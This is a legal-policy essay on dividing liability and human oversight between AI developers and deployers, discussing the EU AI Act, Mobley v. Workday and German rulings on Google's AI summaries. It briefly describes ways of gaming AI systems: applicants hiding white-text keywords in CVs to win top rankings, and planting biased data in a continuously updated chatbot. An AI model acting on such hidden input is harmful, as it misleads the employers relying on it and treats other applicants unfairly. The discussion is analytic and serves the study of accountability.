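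In the third version, the hospital's own data team has retrained the model on last year's records. A faulty program had labelled many septic patients in those records as healthy, so the new model gives similar patients low scores. If the developer's plan did not allow for this retraining, and the retraining made the system too inaccurate to meet the Act's requirements, the hospital has made a substantial modification. The hospital is then the provider, and should have checked the labels under Article 10 and obtained a new assessment before using the model.

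The hospital is then probably liable as a manufacturer too, so the woman need not prove carelessness. A publicly funded hospital might dispute this, because the directive concerns products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity. The original developer would avoid liability only if the retraining was outside its control. If it had supplied the retraining tool and encouraged hospitals to use it, as Epic did with the second version of its model, it would have agreed to the change, and the woman could probably claim from either organisation. A contract between them might settle who finally pays, but could not reduce her claim.

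### The case against compulsory oversight

All these rules assume that a person watching a system can make it safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on this assumption. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems appear safe and allowing governments to adopt software they should have rejected. Officials and developers can also blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

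Green would put the burden on the institution instead. A public body would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the body could adopt the system.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a human does not by itself improve decisions and should not be used to deflect accountability. The EDPS rejects the assumption that a system will hand over control in unusual cases, since the system may have no mechanism for doing so. It also doubts that people and machines naturally make up for each other's weaknesses.

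In one of its examples, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. In another example, police in Durham made the final decision about suspects but frequently followed a risk score. The EDPS proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

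Operators may have the authority to override a system but be afraid to use it. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate to override a recommendation in case it later proves correct. A doctor who dismisses a correct sepsis alert made that choice alone, whereas a doctor who follows a wrong one can partly blame the software. If a hospital punishes only doctors who dismiss correct alerts, its staff will learn to follow the alerts.

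Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires more than having a person present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, reads Article 14 as requiring a person who can actually override the system. Article 26 also requires that the person have the authority to do so. Bauer also cites draft Commission guidelines under which a developer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer who is unable to overturn its output. An arrangement like Ofqual's advisory group would not satisfy these rules.

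This addresses the complaint about powerless overseers well, but it does not help when overseers have power and use it badly. In the restocking and prediction experiments, people who could freely change a system's output made the results worse. Article 14 requires the design to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak defence. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

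Green's second objection applies less strongly to the AI Act than to many of the policies he studied. The Act requires accuracy and sound data as well as oversight, so a developer cannot lawfully sell a poor model on the grounds that a nurse will catch its mistakes. The liability rules also make it harder to use the nurse as a scapegoat, because if the software was defective, the developer owes the patient full compensation even when the nurse should have noticed.

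The Act lacks Green's demand for evidence. It does not expressly require a developer or deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. Regulators can easily check whether a hospital appointed and trained an overseer, but, as Bauer argues, they can hardly tell whether that person could intervene effectively. A test with planted errors, much like the mystery-shopping exercises that the UK regulator suggests, would show them. The test should also include correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would score well.

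The Act's strictest oversight rule applies to certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule has a related weakness, because a second person helps only if the two make different mistakes. Meta's procedure also required two reviewers to agree, yet the harmless Colombian cartoon entered its bank.

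### Duties without the evidence to meet them

An organisation can have a duty under the Act but lack the information to perform it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this problem with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They considered a recruitment system that uses another firm's language model to read applications, score them and draw up a shortlist. The organisation that builds the recruitment system is its provider and must show that it complies with the Act, but much of the evidence it needs, such as the language model's training data, belongs to the model's supplier.

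If the provider cannot find out how the model treats, say, career breaks, it cannot explain this in the instructions. A recruiter who relies on those instructions then has no particular reason to question a low score for someone who spent three years caring for a parent. Punzi and colleagues conclude that missing information about the model weakens the deployer's oversight and ultimately affects the applicants.

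Article 25 partly remedies this by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. Once the high-risk duties start, a supplier that breaches this requirement can be fined. But the Act also protects trade secrets, and a small recruitment firm has little bargaining power against a large AI company. The firm can still test the finished system on invented applications that differ in only one respect, such as a career break. This doesn't require access to the training data and would reveal some unfair patterns, though not their cause.

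Deployers also have to pass information to developers. Under Article 72, developers are supposed to learn from a system's use, but the hospital has the information about overrides, patients' outcomes and faults in its local data. Article 26 requires the hospital to inform the developer "where relevant" and does not mention overrides. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. If the template included the number of overrides and a rechecked sample of them, developers would have a better chance of spotting faults like the missing family histories in Allegheny County, which staff worked around but did not repair.

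Injured claimants start with the least evidence, so the Product Liability Directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

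These rules work best when the defendant has the evidence. If the woman who lost her leg sues only the developer, the developer can disclose its training data and test results but may never have received her lactate reading. The hospital has that reading, and she would need to use other laws to get it, such as those that give her the right to see her own personal data.

Some of the records may be gone by the time an injured person sues. The AI Act requires developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. The logs also don't have to show what the doctor thought. The Act expressly requires logs to include the names of the people who checked a result only for systems that identify people remotely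 from their physical features. If a hospital saves the displayed score, the model version, the inputs and the doctor's decision in each patient's file, it could still determine two years later whether an error came from a wrong unit of measurement or a badly retrained model.

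## A proposal to divide liability by the source of the data problem

The European rules divide responsibility mainly by role, so much depends on who counts as the developer. While the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposed dividing responsibility by what had gone wrong with the data. The division would depend on whether the system keeps taking in new data after launch, and whether the data problem arose by itself or because of how people behaved around the system.

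### Four combinations and who pays

The proposal's example of "one-shot deployment" is a number plate reader that opens the barrier of a parking garage. Number plates hardly change, so once the model can read them it seldom needs new data. The example of "continuous deployment" is a chatbot, which soon becomes less useful without fresh data and feedback from users.

Under the proposal, a data problem is "exogenous" if it arises independently of what the developer and users do, and "endogenous" if it comes from behaviour around the system, especially from people trying to game it.

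| | Garage plate reader (deployed once) | Chatbot (updated continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| **Exogenous problem** | Developer liable, for example when a country changes the layout of its plates | Developer liable, for example when the chatbot handles a language badly because little text exists in it |
| **Endogenous problem** | Deployer liable, for example when a driver gets in with a fake plate | Developer and deployer jointly liable, for example when somebody plants biased data |

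A new plate layout affects every garage that bought the system, and the developer can fix the problem for all of them with one update. A fake plate is different because the camera reads it correctly. The garage can deal with it in other ways, such as also asking for a ticket.

The chatbot in the example is Bing AI, which Microsoft built on a language model from OpenAI. The firm that runs a chatbot sees the conversations, and the firm that trains the model decides what to learn from them, so each could stop some attacks that the other would miss. Joint liability usually lets an injured person claim the full amount from either firm, and that firm can then seek a contribution from the other.

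Kretschmer and colleagues would also replace the Act's complicated duties for high-risk systems with a single joint duty to correct unlawful outputs quickly. This duty would apply to continuously updated systems, and developers could not pass it on to their customers by contract. A developer could escape liability only by disclosing enough about its inputs. For open-source models, which anyone can download and change, the deployer that adapted the model would be the first to be held liable for harm.

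### Why they prefer liability to rules on data and oversight

The draft Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Kretschmer and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether data are free of errors without knowing the ground truth, which developers seldom have in full. Paywalls, privacy law and copyright law put some of it out of reach. Even perfect data go out of date. The final Act requires data to be error-free only as far as possible, which answers much of this objection.

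Their case against human oversight has held up better. People cannot read every output of a large system, so they have to check samples, which miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 100,000 and reviewers read 10,000 random answers, there is about a 90 per cent chance that they see no dangerous ones. Reviewers may also be too slow to prevent the harm. Experts who could do the job well are expensive, the work is dull, and moderating disturbing content can damage people's mental health. Kretschmer and colleagues conclude that oversight helps only with systematic faults, and only if somebody notices the pattern. That is too sweeping. Before anyone had identified the fault in Allegheny County's scores, hotline staff made up for many that were too low, though they had the advantage of handling one report at a time and being able to open the family's file.

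The last reason is economic. Suppose retraining the garage system would cost the developer €60,000, keep €20,000 of business that the developer would otherwise lose, and save garages and drivers €100,000. Retraining is worth doing overall, but it would leave the developer €40,000 worse off. If the developer has to pay for the garages' and drivers' losses, retraining leaves it €60,000 better off. Liability also gives the developer a reason to keep track of its training data, because it can't repair a fault whose source it can't find.

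Joint liability weakens this incentive if the firms share the compensation. Suppose the losses are only €70,000 and each firm pays half. Retraining would save the developer €35,000 in compensation and €20,000 in business, which is less than the €60,000 it costs. The deployer would also save €35,000, so it could offer €10,000 towards the work, and both firms would gain. Kretschmer and colleagues expect joint liability to encourage such cooperation. Two large companies could probably cooperate in this way, but a developer with thousands of small customers would find it hard to collect a contribution from each.

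They also don't want developers to bear all the liability. Heavy liability favours large firms that can afford the legal risk, and it may steer developers towards products for which somebody else would be liable.

### Where the matrix gives odd answers

Many of the errors in earlier cases were plain mistakes, which fit the matrix badly. If a developer's labelling rules leave out wrinkled tape, the problem depends on the developer's actions, so it isn't exogenous, but nobody has gamed the system. If "endogenous" covers everything that isn't exogenous, a warehouse that bought a camera once and never changed it would be liable for the developer's bad labels. Kretschmer and colleagues are unlikely to want that, yet they classify poor data as endogenous when it results from developers in uncompetitive markets investing too little. The matrix needs an additional rule that whoever makes an avoidable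 mistake in the data is liable for it. Allegheny County would then be liable for the zeros in its data feed if its own staff wrote the faulty queries.

A deployer that retrains the model is another difficulty. A hospital that trains its own copy of Epic's sepsis model resembles the deployer that adapts an open-source model, which suggests that the hospital should be liable first. But the hospital can't choose the method or the inputs, so it has much less freedom than a firm that downloads a model and rebuilds it. And if a pandemic changes the patients, the cause is exogenous and the matrix makes Epic liable, although the hospital sees the change first and can retrain or pause the alerts itself. For changes in the outside world, it would be better to hold liable whichever organisation had both the warning signs and the means to respond. (European law asks instead whether the retraining was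 a substantial modification.)

Sometimes the system itself changes the data. In the simulated hospitals, false alarms led to deaths, and the deaths became labels for the next model. This change is neither exogenous, because it depends on doctors' use of the predictions, nor strategic, because the doctors are trying to help. Under the broad reading of "endogenous", the developer and the hospital are jointly liable if a model retrained once a year counts as continuously deployed; otherwise, the hospital alone is liable. Joint liability fits the facts much better, since the hospital holds the records of what doctors did and the developer decides whether to train on them. A developer that retrains on data from the system's use should not be able to call its product a one-shot system.

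The deployer may also be unable to alter the model. Suppose job applicants learn to hide keywords in white text on their CVs, and an employer's ranking software, bought once and never updated, gives them top marks. The employer is liable under the matrix but cannot change the model. It can still strip out hidden text, read a sample of low-ranked applications, or stop using the software. It is reasonable to hold the employer liable for failing to take such steps, but not for the model's failure to discount hidden keywords. Kretschmer and colleagues describe this problem for chatbots and search tools, writing that the last firm in the chain may lack the knowledge or the power to correct an error, and that making it alone responsible for corrections is "almost impossible". The point is equally true of systems deployed once, though they don't apply it there.

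### The case for making the developer pay

A simpler rule would make the developer liable for nearly everything. The developer chose the training data, the method and the tests, and usually nobody else can inspect them. It can repair a fault once for every customer, whereas each deployer would have to find its own way around it. The developer can also compare errors across customers and spread the cost of compensation over all its sales. An injured person would not have to discover whether a bad label or a new plate layout caused the error, and a developer that had paid could still recover money from a careless customer.

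The argument is weakest where the deployer's own choices cause the harm. If a warehouse manager lowers a threshold against the instructions, or a police force leaves a cleared car on its list, better design might not prevent the harm. A developer that had to pay for such errors would charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones, or stop selling to organisations it couldn't supervise.

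### The case for making the deployer pay

The deployer decides what the system is for, and the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A score that ranks job applications does little damage if the recruiter reads them all, but a great deal if the recruiter stops after the first twenty. The deployer also profits from the use, deals with the people affected and can refuse to act on any output. Most importantly, it often had duties to those people before it bought the software. An employer may not discriminate, and it should not be able to escape that duty by paying a supplier to sort applicants. Connecticut has put this principle into law. Since 1 October 2026, employers there cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

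This argument is strong when applied to an organisation that could have tested the system or done without it, but much weaker when the person with "the last word" is a tired employee with five seconds to decide and no other information.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, whereas the crumple zone of a car protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then gave them control at a very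 difficult moment.

Her warning applies within the deploying organisation as well as between firms. The matrix makes the organisation liable, but the organisation may then discipline the nurse who followed a bad score. A fair test of blame is what that person could have known and done in the time available. Some operators deserve blame under this test. The San Francisco sergeant could easily have read the whole plate, so he was not a crumple zone, even though his department's instructions were poor.

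In the law article *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price explain why organisations so often put people in this position. A human may be kept involved to correct errors, but also to slow a process down, to treat those affected with dignity, or to give the public somebody to hold responsible. These jobs have different requirements. A person needs a name and a title to be answerable, but time, training and independent information to catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to state which job the person is there to do, and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. Courts could use the same idea when they assign blame. For example, a hospital would have a weak case for blaming a nurse who missed an error if it had never decided which errors its nurses were supposed to catch.

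### Penalties as proof that oversight is real

A client usually can't see whether a firm's human overseer could take over from its AI, because the finished work looks the same either way. In his September 2026 model, Bauer considers whether a firm could prove that its overseer is capable by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails. A firm with a capable overseer would rarely have to pay, so it could afford a promise that would ruin a firm with a token one.

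The promise has to exceed the client's loss because some failures can never be proved. The smallest sufficient payment, as a multiple of the loss, is:

1 / (p × (1 − s))

Here p is the chance of proving a failure with independent checks, and s is the share of that chance lost because the checking tool runs on the same AI model as the tool that did the work, and so repeats some of its errors. Suppose a mistake in an AI-assisted audit costs the client €100,000, p is 0.75 and s is one third. The client can then prove only half the failures, so the firm must promise €200,000, twice the loss.

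Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. According to Bauer, American and Austrian courts stay close to compensation for the actual loss. Since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015, English courts can enforce a larger sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that this interest is having a person who can really take over. Clients will pay for that only if large promises help them tell good firms from bad ones, which happens only if courts enforce the promises. The law and the market therefore depend on each other and can settle in either of two states. In his calibration for England, large promises become established if the market expects courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss. If it expects less, courts and firms gradually return to plain compensation.

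Insurers began excluding generative AI from some policies in January 2026. Such exclusions can leave firms' funds and insurance together covering less than 1.77 times the loss. If that lasts long enough, the larger promises disappear and do not return when the insurance does. Clients could still avoid this problem, because a contract can make a payment part of the basic bargain instead of a penalty for breach. Bauer therefore counts only the cost of drafting such contracts as the harm.

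A computer has checked the proofs of the model's core conclusions, so these follow from its assumptions. The assumptions are less secure, because Bauer calibrated the numbers from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and he knows of no court that has accepted human backup as a legitimate interest.

Even so, the formula shows a weakness in the plan of Kretschmer and colleagues. If victims can prove only half of the failures and courts award only the actual loss, a firm expects to pay for half of the harm it causes. In the garage example, the developer would then expect retraining to save it €50,000 in compensation instead of €100,000. It would still retrain, but not if retraining cost slightly more. Rules that make firms keep and disclose records therefore help individual claimants and also give every firm a stronger reason to prevent errors.

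### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether a supplier of hiring software can be held liable for rejections that its customers could have reversed. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on the case, that all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

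American employment law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose. She let Mobley argue that the software had disadvantaged some groups and that Workday was the employers' agent, because it was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age claim.

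Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them up. This argument for deployer liability has some force, because an employer that sets a harsh filter has made its own choice.

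Chang argues that employers' right to override Workday's rejections makes Workday their agent, and so liable along with them, instead of shielding it. One party can be another's agent only if the second party has the right to control the first, even if it never uses that right. Employers can also switch features off, audit the results or end the contract. A supplier that only stored applications and scored nobody would not be an agent. The distinction is sensible, but it is hard to apply to tools that only sort a list that recruiters then read in full.

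The judge's test depends on how much of the decision the software makes, whereas the matrix depends on where the bias came from. Under the matrix, the developer would be liable if the software learned from years in which employers preferred younger people, because the bias existed before the software did. If the software kept learning from recruiters' current choices, liability would probably be joint. Rejected applicants could seldom find out which had happened, so the judge's test is easier for them to use.

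Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reports that in June 2026 the judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants but allowed those concerning Black applicants, women and people over 40. On 10 November Workday asked her not to let the other claims proceed as class actions and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues there is no evidence that its AI scored them. According to Mills, the hearing on the age group is on 9 March 2027. If she agrees to Workday's requests, applicants would have to sue one by one, and few would find that worth the cost.

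### The Munich ruling on AI summaries

Google built and runs the AI summaries at the top of its search results, so it could not blame a customer and blamed its users instead. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam" got a summary that began with "Yes" and attributed dubious business practices to it. The system had confused the publisher with unrelated firms. On 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

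Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links beside the summary. The judges replied that someone who makes a statement usually remains liable for it even if others can disprove it. The summary read as a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the summary would be far less useful than Google claimed. They held Google responsible because it had introduced the AI and nobody else could influence its algorithms, which is the basic argument for developer liability.

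The ruling also suggests that an update may repair a system without ending its owner's liability if nobody can show that the update is permanent. The publisher's lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. Later summaries told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google argued that a machine learning revision had removed the false text and that the danger was over. The judges disagreed, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and its algorithms might produce the claims again, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

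The judges did not decide whether Google must check a summary only after someone complains. In this case the publisher had complained, and Google still had not compared the summary with its sources. A duty that starts with a complaint would be close to the quick correction that Kretschmer and colleagues want, and Google would not have to check every summary in advance.

Other German courts are divided. On 1 June a Berlin court treated AI summaries as a digest of other people's websites and refused to attribute them to the search company, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). That case concerned trade marks and unfair competition, so the decision doesn't flatly contradict Munich's. On 24 September a court in Aachen followed Munich in the case of a doctor whom Google's AI Mode had confused with a convicted professor. Google had refused to act on the doctor's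 complaint, according to Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026). The judges thought Google would have discovered the mistake if it had simply put his objections to its own AI.

The Munich order is provisional. Google was preparing an appeal in mid-June, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, and the press had reported no appeal decision by early December. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may rule on the wider question first, in a separate unfair-competition case from Hamm that Vetrugno (2026) describes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*
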